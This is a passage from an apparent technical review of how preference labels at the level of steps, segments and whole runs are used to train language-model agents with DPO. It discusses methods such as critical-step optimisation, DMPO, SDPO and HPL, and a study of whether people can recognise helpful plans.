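Many steps make little difference to the result, so estimating all their values wastes computation. In *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) train only on steps where they have seen a different action lead to success. They start from failed runs of their agent, an 8-billion-parameter model already trained with SFT. At each step, Claude 3.7 Sonnet proposes five alternative actions, then scores these and the original from 0 to 1. A step becomes a candidate if the original scores below 0.45 and at least one alternative scores above 0.65.

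In the next stage, the program tests Claude's opinion by replacing the original action with a high-scoring alternative and letting the agent finish the run. If the final answer is correct, the alternative and the original form a preference pair for DPO. Because the agent must complete the remaining steps itself, the method excludes good actions that only Claude could have followed up successfully.

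Li and colleagues tested the method on 103 text-only questions from GAIA, which require several steps of reasoning and tool use, and on 100 web-research tasks from XBench-DeepSearch. Scores are averages over three runs.

| Training of the 8B agent | GAIA (%) | XBench |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 35.9 | 23 |
| DPO on whole runs (ETO) | 38.9 | 22 |
| DPO on every step, using Claude's scores | 38.9 | 25 |
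| IPR | 44.6 | 24 |
| Critical Step Optimization | 49.5 | 29 |

The gains over SFT are 14 questions on GAIA and six tasks on XBench. The lead over the next-best method is about five questions on GAIA and four tasks on XBench, which is only suggestive on tests of this size.

Comparing versions of the method is more informative. Using Claude's scores without the verification stage produced 4,126 pairs, and the agent reached 43.6% on GAIA. Adding verification cut the number of pairs to 671 and raised the GAIA score to 49.5%. Verification without Claude's scores produced 1,967 pairs and a GAIA score of 48.5%. So the observed outcomes contributed much more than the judge's opinion, at least when the judge was a language model.

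The paper reports training on 16% of steps. This figure matches 671 out of 4,126, so it is probably the share of Claude's selected pairs that passed verification, in which case the share of all steps would be smaller. Filtering first also limits token use. Constructing the data took about 19% more tokens than having Claude score every step, not counting the agent's original runs.

A successful continuation doesn't prove that the original action caused the failure. Li and colleagues describe one continuation from each alternative and no second attempt from the original action. Suppose the agent would succeed 30% of the time from some state whichever action it took, and the run is in the dataset because the first attempt happened to fail. If five alternatives each get one continuation, the chance that at least one succeeds is 83%, and the program would then wrongly record a critical step. Claude's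 scores should remove many such cases. Rerunning the original action a few times would remove more, and would show how often changing the action made the difference.

Some of the gain also comes from copying Claude, which scored 62.1% on GAIA. Training on pairs in which both actions came from the agent itself raised the agent's score to 42.7%, which gave half of the total improvement.

### Scoring a reflection by the next attempt

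A reflection has no immediate effect that a program could check, but it should help the agent do better next time. *Retroformer* (2023) used this idea to train a small model that writes advice for a larger, frozen one after a failure. Feng, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Retrospective Language Agents via Joint Policy Gradient Optimization*, extended it to train the advice-writer, or reflector, together with the planner that acts. Their agent is called RetroAct. After failed attempt $k$, the reflector writes a reflection, the planner tries the task again, and the reflection earns the difference between the two rewards:

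$$R_{\text{reflection}} = R_{k+1} - R_k$$

If an agent's first database query earns 0.2 and its next one 0.7, the reflection in between earns 0.5.

With Llama-7B models as both planner and reflector, success on ALFWorld rose from 82.8% on the first attempt to 97.0% on the last. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several searches, the score rose from 60.9 to 71.5. Retrying without advice would have produced some of this improvement. A fairer comparison is with a trained planner and an untrained reflector, which Feng and colleagues found improved less over successive attempts. They also found that training only the planner helped more than training only the reflector.

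The reward has a flaw on pass-or-fail tasks. Reflections follow only failures, so $R_k$ is always 0 and the reward is either 0 or 1. If a planner succeeds on half its attempts regardless of advice, half the reflections will receive a reward of 1, and a reflection that makes success less likely will never receive a negative reward. Subtracting the success rate of retries without a reflection would fix both problems but would require more attempts.

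This method would need some adaptation for a generative agent, because its reflections come in the middle of a run and an event such as a coffee tasting normally happens only once. The developer would have to copy the town just before the reflection and run the rest of the event with and without it. Feng and colleagues' results are also relevant to Gao and colleagues' decision to train all six modules as one model. When a single model handled both planning and reflection, performance barely changed on HotpotQA but fell by about 10% on ALFWorld and the database task, where actions look very different from ordinary prose.

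### Labels from people, models and rollouts

The most direct comparison of the three kinds of label comes from mathematics. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) trained reward models on steps labelled by people, by a language model and by rollouts. It tested them on ProcessBench, which measures how well a model locates errors in a solution, and on Best-of-8, which measures how often the solution the reward model scores highest out of eight has the right final answer.

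On ProcessBench, the human labels from Lightman and colleagues' collection gave the best results with the least data, 264,000 training examples. The language model's labels came second with 860,000 examples, and rollout labels came last despite having the largest dataset. On Best-of-8, rollout labels did better than human labels.

The reversal makes sense because the labels measure different things. A rollout label records whether the right answer is still within reach, which is close to what Best-of-8 rewards, while a human label records whether the step is correct. A completer can recover from a wrong step, or reach the right answer through another mistake, so its success is poor evidence that the step was sound. The comparison with human labels is weaker because they covered different solutions from the others. But the language model and the rollouts labelled the same data, and training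 on the language model's labels generalised better to hard problems.

For an agent, the choice between these labels depends on what the developer wants. A step the agent can recover from is acceptable if only the result matters, but not if the step itself can do harm. If the agent that deletes its database backup too early still completes the transfer in nine runs out of ten, the deletion has a value of 0.9. Waiting might raise that to 1.0, but five rollouts are far too few to detect a difference of 0.1 reliably.

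### What rollouts require

The backup example also shows that rollouts require the developer to be able to restore an earlier state. This is possible at any step in a simulated shop or household, but not with a live database, a sent email or a conversation with a customer. A copy of the system will be only as useful as it is accurate. Rollouts would also reward the hidden hints of nationality in *MONA*'s loan experiment, because the hints led to higher scores.

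Judging a step by what follows it also requires someone to decide what counts as success. In Gao and colleagues' social events, language models score the finished run, so any bias in their scores would affect the label of every earlier step. Having a person judge the step directly at least avoids this problem.

Rollout labels also require heavy computation. *SCAN* (2025) names this and a high rate of noise as their two main problems, and reducing one usually makes the other worse. Giving five rollouts to every candidate in SimPref's 28,011 decisions would have taken about 420,000 simulated continuations, each running to the end of its event.

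*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) needs fewer rollouts because it uses a binary search. It runs rollouts from the middle of a failed solution. If any succeed, it looks for the first error in the second half, and otherwise in the first half. It then repeats the test on that half. For a solution of 64 steps, this means testing about 6 points instead of 64. But accepting a step after a single success lets many mistakes through. If the completer can recover from a bad step 10% of the time, at least one of five rollouts will succeed 41% of the time. This would happen more often with agents that can undo their mistakes, as UI-TARS learned to do.

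Finally, a rollout measures what happens when the agent continues from a step, while an annotator may approve the step because of how they would continue from it themselves. Rollouts and annotations can therefore rank the same steps differently even if both are accurate.

### Choosing among runs that all succeeded

Outcome labels cannot distinguish between runs that all succeeded. Datasets for coding agents often contain only successful runs, because developers usually keep just the runs whose final code passes the tests and train on those with SFT. In one such run the agent may find the bug in 36 steps, while in another it takes 73 and repeatedly has to kill stalled commands, yet SFT trains the model to imitate both.

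Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Quality, Not Just Outcome*, scored 155,144 successful runs by the quality of their steps. A simple program calculates the score from the log, without a language model. It measures, among other things, whether the agent narrows its search, whether its actions match its stated intentions and whether it tries something different after an error. To check the score, five software-engineering students compared pairs of successful runs on the same tasks. Their verdicts matched the program's 78.7% of the time, excluding pairs where the verdict changed with the order of presentation.

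The researchers then trained copies of a 30-billion-parameter model on 1,024 runs each and tested them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. The model solved 24.4% before this training, 24.8% after training on randomly chosen successful runs, 27.6% after training on the highest-scoring runs, and 21.8% after training on the lowest-scoring runs. Imitating successful but low-scoring runs seems to have made the model worse. Training on runs that GPT-4o rated highly gave the best result, 28.4%. However, scoring the eligible runs with GPT-4o would cost an estimated \$2,750, while the program could score the full collection for well under a dollar.

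Run length explains little of the difference. Training on the shortest runs gave 24.2%, while training on high-scoring runs of the same lengths as the random ones gave 27.0%. The evidence is weak, because the researchers trained each version only once and the lead over random selection is 14 problems out of 500. In preliminary tests with a 7-billion-parameter model, there was no stable difference between the selection methods.

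## The case for comparing longer stretches of a run

Selecting good runs for SFT means judging each run as a whole. DPO can do the same by comparing one run with another. Some researchers argue that whole runs, or at least stretches of several steps, make better preference pairs than single steps. *Solving the Granularity Mismatch* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent fetching an apple from a fridge. The agent has to walk to the fridge, open the door and take the apple, and opening the door is useless unless the agent then takes something out.

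In principle, rollouts capture such connections, because they include whatever follows a step. Gao, Sun and colleagues reply that developers rarely have the budget to run enough of them. Opening a door changes the chance of success only a little, and with five rollouts, noise can easily hide that change. Completing the errand should change the chance of success more.

### Direct preference optimisation on whole runs

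*Trial and Error* (2024) applied DPO to whole runs in a method called exploration-based trajectory optimisation (ETO), which later researchers often use as a baseline. The agent first learns from expert runs through SFT, then attempts the training tasks itself. The developer pairs each failure with a successful run on the same task and trains the agent on these pairs with DPO. The agent then attempts the tasks again and produces new failures.

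Since a run's log-probability is a sum over its actions, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{run}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\sum_{t=0}^{T^+-1} \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t^+ \mid s_t^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t^+ \mid s_t^+)} - \sum_{t=0}^{T^--1} \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t^- \mid s_t^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t^- \mid s_t^-)}\right)\right]$$

The plus signs mark the better run and the minus signs the worse one. $T^+$ and $T^-$ are their lengths, and $s_t$ is the text of the run so far.

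Every step of the better run has the same weight in this loss, whether it was decisive, irrelevant or a mistake. An update therefore raises the probability of the mistakes in a successful run and lowers the probability of the sound steps in a failed one. Identical steps at the start of both runs are an exception, because they appear in both sums and cancel. *Trial and Error* lists as a limitation ETO's assumption that a failed agent went wrong from the very beginning. It suggests using GPT-4 to find the first bad action and comparing only what comes after it.

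Training on many pairs may partly correct the problem. If a harmless step appears equally often in better and worse runs, the updates that raise and lower its probability roughly cancel. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, looked for this effect in a small model trained with DPO on pairs of complete summaries. In a correct summary of a post about a job offer, they changed the offer from \$38,000 to \$250,000 and the entry-level position to a management one. The model's implicit reward dropped on the false words and changed little elsewhere, although nobody had labelled individual words. They describe this evidence as early and qualitative. A summary is also much shorter than an agent's run, and the model gets no response from an environment while writing it.

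### When the normalising terms cancel

Comparing runs also raises a mathematical problem. When two outputs respond to the same context, the term $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears in both rewards and cancels. Two runs start in the same state but then pass through different states. If we apply the one-step formula to each step, every state adds its own $\beta \log Z(s_t)$, and the terms for differing states don't cancel. Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, conclude that the derivation of DPO doesn't extend to tasks with several turns.

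Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues show that it does extend if each action fully determines the next state. Let $V^*(s)$ be the most that an agent can expect to earn from state $s$ onwards, after subtracting the penalty for departing from the reference model. The best policy then satisfies

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = r(s_t, a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

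The left side is the implicit reward of a step. It is positive if the step's immediate reward and the position it leads to are together worth more than the position the agent was in before the step.

Suppose a run earns a single reward of 1 at the end, and its three steps start from states worth 0.5, 0.7 and 0.4. The implicit rewards are 0.2, −0.3 and 0.6. They add up to 0.5, which is the total reward minus the value of the first state. The values in between have disappeared because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. In general,

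$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t) - V^*(s_0)$$

Both runs start from $s_0$, so $V^*(s_0)$ cancels when we subtract one run from the other, leaving exactly the ETO loss. The runs can have different lengths, but both must end in a state from which no further reward can come. We also assume that later rewards count as much as earlier ones and that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model applied to total reward.

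The example also shows that a bad step in a winning run can have a negative implicit reward under the ideal policy, but a model can learn such values only by comparing many runs.

### What chance adds

The condition that an action determines the next state holds when a model writes a single reply, because the next state is just the old text with one more token. It fails for an agent whose surroundings are unpredictable. The equation for one step then contains the average value of the possible next states, and the sum over a run gains an extra term:

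$$\sum_t r(s_t, a_t) = V^*(s_0) + \sum_t \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} + \sum_t \Big(V^*(s_{t+1}) - \mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t, a_t\big]\Big)$$

The last sum measures luck, meaning how much better things turned out than the agent could have expected. It doesn't cancel between two runs, and the ETO loss leaves it out.

For example, Ana might ask a neighbour for a lift to the rehearsal in the same words in two runs, and the neighbour might agree in one and refuse in the other. The request cancels out of the loss, so training attributes the difference in outcome to what Ana did afterwards, even if she handled both situations equally well. The run a developer picks as better will, on average, also be the luckier one. This matters most in social simulations, where another model's sampled replies determine much of what happens.

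### A correction for length

Shi and colleagues take a different route, which they call direct multi-turn preference optimisation (DMPO). Instead of penalising changes in the agent's choice at each state, they penalise changes in how often it visits each combination of state and action. This frequency, with later visits discounted by $\gamma$, is the *occupancy measure* $d^\pi(s,a)$. The best solution resembles the one in ordinary DPO:

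$$d^{\pi^*}(s,a) = \frac{1}{Z}\, d^{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(s,a)\, e^{r(s,a)/\beta}$$

$Z$ is now a single constant that doesn't depend on the state. However, the term $\beta \log Z$ appears once for each step, so a 25-step run has more of it than a 10-step run and the two totals don't cancel. Shi and colleagues therefore divide each run's discounted reward by the sum of its discounts. After this change, $\beta \log Z$ appears exactly once in each run. The resulting loss is the ETO loss with each step multiplied by a weight:

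$$\varphi(t, T) = \gamma^t\, \frac{1 - \gamma^{T-t}}{1 - \gamma^T}$$

The first step has a weight of 1, and later steps have less.

Unequal length is thus an obstacle for the occupancy measure but not for the argument of Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues. DMPO assumes that people compare runs by average reward per step instead of total reward. Ma, Kong and colleagues (2025) object in *SDPO* that Shi and colleagues justify this only by the fact that it removes $Z$. They also argue that the discount enters twice. The best occupancy measure may also be impossible to achieve, because an agent can reach a state only through the steps that lead to it and so can't freely choose how often to visit each state. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their loss as a good approximation.

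DMPO is still in use. *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026) applied it to pairs of higher- and lower-scoring runs in a command-line terminal, on the grounds that plain DPO ignores the changing states. But a terminal usually gives the same response to the same command, so it is close to the deterministic case, where plain DPO is exact.

### How length can lower the loss by itself

The stronger argument for a correction is practical, because without one the loss can fall even when the model has learned nothing about which steps were good. Suppose a preferred run has 10 steps and a rejected run has 25, and training lowers the log-probability of every step by 0.5. The preferred run's log-probability falls by 5 and the rejected run's by 12.5, so the gap between them widens by 7.5. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.387.

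DMPO's weights reduce this effect, but how far depends on $\gamma$:

| Weighting of steps | Preferred run, 10 steps | Rejected run, 25 steps | Widening of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (ETO) | −5.0 | −12.5 | 7.5 |
| DMPO, $\gamma = 0.99$ | −2.7 | −6.2 | 3.5 |
| DMPO, $\gamma = 0.9$ | −2.3 | −4.0 | 1.7 |
| DMPO, $\gamma = 0.5$ | −1.0 | −1.0 | less than 0.01 |

With $\gamma = 0.5$ the effect almost vanishes, but only because the loss gives very little weight to later steps. The sixth step has about 3% of the weight of the first.

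Shi and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this. They grouped rejected runs by length and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each group to carry out simulated science experiments. As the rejected runs grew longer, the model's score fell quickly with plain DPO but stayed fairly stable with DMPO. A small $\gamma$ worked best when the rejected runs were full of repeated actions or meaningless text, and a larger one worked best when the runs were better.

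The overall benefit was modest. When trained with the low-quality rejected runs, DMPO beat DPO in 8 of 10 comparisons on shopping, science and household tasks, but the average gain was only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. With better rejected runs, DMPO scored 0.724 on familiar science tasks, against 0.685 for ETO, and was within 0.01 of ETO on the other two test sets.

### Training on the turns that matter

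Ma and colleagues propose segment-level direct preference optimisation (SDPO), which compares stretches of conversation longer than a single turn but shorter than the whole. They used SOTOPIA, a set of simulated conversations in which each character has a private goal, such as getting a good price. GPT-4o rates how far a character achieves its goal, from 0 to 10, and how the relationship develops, from −5 to 5.

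The researchers first trained Llama-3.1-8B on conversations by GPT-4-turbo, then collected the trained agent's conversations that had a goal score below 7. In each one, GPT-4o picked a turn that was important for the goal and could have been better. The agent replayed the conversation five times from just before that turn, and the researchers kept the best continuation if it scored higher than the original. GPT-4o then chose the segment of the new conversation that had raised the score, and the researchers paired it with an equally long segment of the old one. This gave 1,019 pairs, and 89% of the segments were three turns long.

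Restarting from the weak turn keeps the earlier turns the same in both conversations, so training doesn't penalise them. It also gives the other speaker less opportunity to change the direction of the conversation by chance. Ma and colleagues give such changes as one reason why whole conversations are a noisy basis for comparison.

The researchers then varied the length of the segments:

| Turns compared | Goal score, talking to itself | Goal score, talking to GPT-4o |
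|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 7.81 | 7.53 |
| 1 rejected, 1 preferred (ordinary DPO) | 7.95 | 7.80 |
| 3 rejected, 3 preferred | 8.40 | 8.10 |
| 5 rejected, 5 preferred | 8.34 | 8.09 |
| Equal, length chosen by GPT-4o (SDPO) | 8.56 | 8.13 |
| 1 rejected, 3 preferred | 7.77 | 7.68 |
| 3 rejected, 5 preferred | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| 3 rejected, 1 preferred | collapsed | collapsed |
| 5 rejected, 3 preferred | collapsed | collapsed |
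| All turns from the weak one onwards | 8.19 | 7.97 |
| Whole conversations (ETO) | 8.29 | 8.02 |

Three turns clearly did better than one, and five did no better than three. This is fairly good evidence that a single turn is too small a unit in these conversations, especially as SDPO also beat ordinary DPO with a second base model, Mistral. But a three-turn pair also trains the model on three times as many turns as a one-turn pair. Three separate one-turn comparisons, each with its own shared context, would have been a useful control. The advantage of letting GPT-4o choose the length is less certain, because most of the segments it chose had three turns and Ma and colleagues tested each model only once.

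They attribute the poor results with unequal segments to normalising terms that fail to cancel, but that doesn't explain why training collapsed only when the rejected segment was longer. The length effect may explain this better. When the rejected segment is longer, the model can keep reducing the loss by making everything less likely, because log-probabilities have no lower limit. If the preferred segment is longer, the model would have to make everything more likely, which works only until the probabilities approach 1. In whole conversations, either side may be longer, so the effect partly averages out.

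The derivation of SDPO also has a gap. Ma and colleagues use the occupancy measure and make the segments equally long so that $Z$ cancels. Earlier turns in a segment affect how often the agent reaches later ones, so their definitions imply decreasing weights, such as 3, 2 and 1 for three turns, but their loss weights the turns equally. The equation of Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues gives a better justification in the deterministic case. Over any stretch of a run, the implicit rewards add up to the reward earned in the stretch plus the change in $V^*$ from its start to its end. Two stretches that start from the same state can therefore be compared, provided that the label also accounts for the state in which each one ends. SDPO's labels roughly do so, because they depend on the scores of complete conversations.

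GPT-4o's role is another reason for caution, since it located the weak turns, chose the segments and scored the results. Three of the researchers checked 40 pairs. On average, they judged the location of the weak turn correct in 27.3 pairs, ambiguous in 10.7 and wrong in 2.0. In the ambiguous cases, they found GPT-4o's choice reasonable but couldn't tell whether it was the best one.

### Combining runs, groups and steps

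In hierarchical preference learning (HPL), Gao, Sun and colleagues train an agent on comparisons of several lengths at once. They divide an expert run into groups of actions, such as all those needed to clean an apple. For each group, the agent writes an alternative of the same length from the same starting point. They estimate each group's value using five rollouts from where it ends. The total loss adds the loss from these group comparisons to an SFT loss, a DPO loss on whole runs and the loss from IPR, Xiong and colleagues' rollout method, which compares everything from a given step onwards.

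The order of training matters too. The model first trains on short groups with a large difference in value, then on some that are longer or harder to tell apart, and finally on all of them.

The table gives scores for Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over three training runs. Only the last column includes success rates on WebShop and InterCodeSQL.

| Training | ALFWorld, familiar | ALFWorld, new | WebShop | InterCodeSQL | Average |
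|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 67.6 | 73.6 | 60.6 | 66.7 | 60.9 |
| ETO | 72.6 | 77.9 | 61.9 | 68.3 | 63.5 |
| IPR | 73.1 | 78.1 | 62.0 | 68.9 | 63.8 |
| HPL, groups of three actions | 85.7 | 78.6 | 62.0 | 69.4 | 66.3 |
| HPL, groups chosen by GPT-4o | 82.6 | 84.1 | 63.0 | 70.4 | 67.3 |

Comparing longer stretches seems to help most when the task itself divides into longer stretches of work. Most of the gain comes from the household tasks in ALFWorld, where runs can last up to 30 turns and consist of recognisable errands. The best version of HPL beats IPR by only 1.0 points on shopping tasks and 1.5 points on database tasks, both of which end after 10 turns at most.

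ETO and IPR score almost the same here, but IPR led by 3 points in Xiong and colleagues' own tests on Llama-2-7B. Their ranking evidently depends on the model and the setup.

Gao, Sun and colleagues report that removing the comparison of groups hurt performance more than removing either of the other two comparisons. The training order also accounts for much of the method's lead over IPR. When the 7B model was trained on all the groups from the start, its average fell from 67.8 to 65.3, which removed over half of that lead. A 1.5B model lost about a third of its lead.

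They also offer a proof that groups of a suitable length greatly reduce noise at the cost of a small, controllable bias. The suitable length is

$$k = \left\lceil \log_\gamma \frac{(1-\gamma)\,\epsilon}{2\beta R_{\max}} \right\rceil$$

where $\epsilon$ is the tolerated bias and $R_{\max}$ the largest reward. With the experiments' $\beta$ of 0.3, a maximum reward of 1, a tolerance of 0.1 and a discount of 0.9, this gives 39 steps, which is longer than any run in the tests. A discount closer to 1, which Gao, Sun and colleagues say suits their tasks, would make it longer still. The case for groups of about three actions therefore rests on the experiments and not on the proof.

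Scoring groups of steps takes fewer model calls than scoring individual steps because there are fewer groups. On ALFWorld, scoring the groups chosen by GPT-4o took about 221,000 calls, compared with 750,000 for the steps in IPR. But the full method uses both kinds of data, so a developer has to score the individual steps as well.

### The defence of single steps

Pairs of single steps avoid most of these difficulties. Both outputs respond to the same context, so the normalising terms cancel without any assumption about how the environment behaves. If a person labels the pair before the environment responds, luck in the outcome can't affect the label. Neither output can outweigh the other by having more steps, although one may still contain more tokens. The label also identifies the decision that needs to change.

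In *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling*, Xiong, Payani and Fekri (2026) used this kind of pair to train models to reason. They examined 100 failed attempts and found that the first error could come almost anywhere, so the final result gave little indication of where to correct the model. Their method samples two candidates for the next step and estimates each one's chance of leading to a correct answer. It keeps the pair only if one candidate is about 1.5 times as likely to succeed as the other. The method needs only the ranking of the two, which they note is easier to get right than the exact probabilities. Their models outperformed ones trained by reinforcement learning on final answers, but those models also had a new design with a separate planner, so the step pairs explain only part of the improvement. Reasoning also doesn't involve an unpredictable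 environment, as agents' tasks often do.

Truong, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning*, provide evidence from agents that use search and other tools. They trained a 7B model with DPO on whole runs, then with an additional loss on pairs of steps:

| Training | Bamboogle | 2Wiki | GAIA | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.4% | 60.0% | 17.2% | 16.7% |
| DPO on whole runs | 61.6% | 61.5% | 21.3% | 30.0% |
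| DPO on whole runs and steps | 76.0% | 76.0% | 36.2% | 43.3% |

Bamboogle and 2Wiki consist of questions that need several searches, and AIME24 is a mathematics competition. Adding pairs of steps improved results on Bamboogle, 2Wiki and GAIA much more than DPO on whole runs had, while on AIME24 each gave a gain of 13.3 points. But Truong and colleagues pair a step from a successful run with a similar step from a failed run, so the contexts differ and the normalising terms don't cancel as they would with a shared context. Their similarity measure even gives higher scores to steps with the same action, so training can reward an action in one run and penalise it in the other. More specific labels apparently helped despite these flaws.

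The experiments therefore don't identify one best unit to compare. Stretches of about three turns worked better than single turns in social conversations, groups of actions helped most with household errands, and adding comparisons of steps to comparisons of whole runs helped with search. Only Ma and colleagues directly compared single steps with longer stretches. None of the preference pairs came from human judgements.

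A single output can also cover a long stretch of behaviour, as Ana's plan for the afternoon determines what she does for several hours. An annotator can compare two such plans as courses of action from the same context, without the mathematical problems of comparing two runs. An importance score or a line of dialogue covers much less, so the case for comparing longer stretches is stronger for the modules that produce those outputs than for planning.

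## Do people recognise a step that helps?

An annotator who compares two plans for Ana's afternoon has to predict which one will work better. Training on such choices makes sense only if people predict better than chance. Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*. They asked people to choose between two plans, then measured which plan led to better results.

### Choosing a plan and then using it

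Balepur and colleagues built an interface called Planorama, where 126 people answered 300 multi-step questions, half of them school mathematics and half trivia. For each question, a language model wrote two plans of about three steps that guided the solver without giving away the answer. The researchers told the model to make the two plans differ in detail, length and strategy, and checked the results by hand.

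Participants first saw both plans and picked the one they expected to help them answer more accurately and quickly, or marked them as tied. The program then gave them one of the two plans at random, whatever they had picked. They worked through its steps one at a time, with a calculator for mathematics or a Wikipedia search for trivia, and had three minutes to answer. The study collected 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 attempts to use a plan.

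Nobody could try both plans for a question, because after the first attempt they would know the answer. A plan might therefore look helpful only because it went to better solvers. To correct for this, Balepur and colleagues used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's skill and the difficulty of test items together. In simplified form, the chance that person $j$ answers correctly with question-and-plan combination $i$ is

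$$\Pr(\text{correct}) = \sigma\big(\gamma_i(\theta_j - \beta_i)\big)$$

where $\theta_j$ is the person's skill, $\beta_i$ the difficulty of the combination, and $\gamma_i$ how sharply the chance of success depends on skill. A similar equation covers the time people took when they answered correctly. Of two plans for the same question, the one with the lower difficulty helped more.

The researchers also had an agent based on GPT-4o follow the same plans with similar tools. The table shows how often each way of choosing picked the plan that helped more. Random choice would score 50%, and a tie counts as half.

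| Way of choosing | Helped people, maths | Helped people, trivia | Helped the agent, maths | Helped the agent, trivia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's preferences | 52.0% | 55.7% | 55.3% | 49.0% |
| GPT-4o's preferences | 58.7% | 56.3% | 52.7% | 54.3% |
| Six reward models (range) | 51.3–60.0% | 50.7–53.3% | 38.7–43.3% | 34.7–42.7% |
| The agent's own success | 57.3% | 62.7% | – | – |

People's preferences were hardly better than chance. The two figures, 52.0% and 55.7%, each come from 150 questions and have a standard error of about 4 points, so neither is clearly above 50%. The average over all 300 questions is 53.8%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 48% to 59%.

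The program assigned plans at random, so some participants used the plan they had picked and others used the one they had turned down. The two groups' accuracy and speed were mostly the same, so participants weren't simply choosing plans that suited them personally and not others.

The measure of helpfulness is noisy, with fewer than ten attempts per plan on average, which is one reason to doubt the result. Noise pulls every figure in the table towards 50%. Suppose the measured order of the two plans is right only 75% of the time, and its errors are independent of people's choices. If people recognise the truly better plan at a rate $q$, the observed agreement is $0.75q + 0.25(1-q)$. Setting this equal to 0.538 gives $q \approx 0.58$, so even with this much noise, people's ability to recognise the better plan would be small.

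A more serious doubt is whether the two plans differed enough for anyone to tell them apart. Balepur and colleagues report that the better plan in each pair led to clearly higher accuracy and speed. But they sorted the plans by their measured results, which would produce a gap by chance even if the two were equally good. The agent predicted which trivia plan helped people 62.7% of the time, about three standard errors above chance. This is better evidence that the plans really differed, at least for trivia, and that people mostly missed the difference.

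### What made a plan look good

Balepur and colleagues then looked for features that predicted which plan people would choose. People preferred shorter plans, and each extra step lowered the share of participants who picked a plan by about 12 percentage points in mathematics and 8 in trivia. In trivia they also preferred plans that reused words from the question, and in mathematics they preferred repetitive wording, perhaps because "find this, then find that" looks well organised.

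These features explained about an eighth of the variation in people's preferences and almost none of the variation in helpfulness. Shorter trivia plans did help people more, so brevity was not always a misleading cue. The reward models and GPT-4o relied much more on surface features, which explained 37% of the variation in their preferences on mathematics and 58% on trivia.

On 129 of the 300 questions, most people preferred the less helpful plan. Balepur and colleagues read all of these cases and found some common patterns, including plans with a flaw that appeared only in use. For example, one trivia question asked which country the Auckland Aces' sport came from. People preferred the plan that looked this up with a single search, but when someone tried it, the search tool returned an irrelevant page. The longer plan split the search in two, and everyone who used it answered correctly.

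In other cases, people preferred plans with attractive but misleading wording. For a question about notable works by the director Andrew Stanton, they preferred a plan to look for his "biggest box office hit" over one that mentioned his "major films". Five users searched for the hit and landed on the page for *John Carter*, which didn't help them. In one mathematics question, every participant chose a neatly structured plan that gave the wrong answer, apparently because the correct plan ended with an unnecessary instruction to round the result.

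People also trusted familiar methods too much. One problem gave a basketball player's points over 15 games and asked for her average number of three-pointers. Most people chose to work with season totals and divide at the end. Only 30% of those who used this plan got the answer right on the first attempt, while everyone who used the plan that worked out a single game succeeded.

In a sample of 100 failed attempts with the least helpful plans, most failures came from carrying out a correct step badly, so a plan could be unhelpful without being wrong. To predict such a failure, a person has to know how the solver will behave as well as whether the plan is sound.

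### From short questions to agents

Planorama is only indirect evidence about labels for agents. People carried out most of the plans themselves, on questions with one right answer and a three-minute limit. Participants also chose the plan they thought would help them, not GPT-4o, so their poor record at predicting the agent's success is weaker evidence against their judgement than it seems. Nobody trained a model on either the preferences or the measured results.

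The plans had also passed a quality check, so participants were choosing between two reasonable options. An annotator in a social simulation often has an easier choice, for example between inviting a guest and doing nothing useful. In the mathematics experiments by Lightman and colleagues, labellers could find errors when they knew the final answer, which suggests that people can recognise clear mistakes. Planorama suggests that they have much more trouble ranking two competent plans.

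Gao and colleagues think DPO adds most when several candidate steps are plausible and differ only in how well they fit the situation. But Planorama gives the least reason to trust people's preferences in those cases.

### What a label for a step means

An annotator who prefers step B to step A may mean that B is better in itself, that B will lead to a better result, or that B is closer to what a good agent would do. Reinforcement learning researchers have studied these meanings using short stretches of behaviour called segments.

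The usual assumption is that people add up the rewards they see within a segment, a sum known as the *partial return*:

$$\Pr(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \text{logistic}\left(\sum_{\sigma_1} r - \sum_{\sigma_2} r\right)$$

Here $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the segments and $r$ is the reward of each step. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives examples where this seems wrong. In one, a car speeds towards a wall but hasn't hit it yet, while another car avoids a crash but gets scraped. The first car has the higher partial return, because only the second has received a penalty, but most people would prefer what the second driver did.

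Knox and colleagues proposed that people judge by *regret* instead, meaning how far a segment falls short of the best possible decisions:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\big]$$

$V^*$ and $Q^*$ are the expected rewards from the definition of advantage, assuming the agent acts as well as possible from then on. Each term is the negative of the action's advantage, so the segment with less regret has more total advantage.

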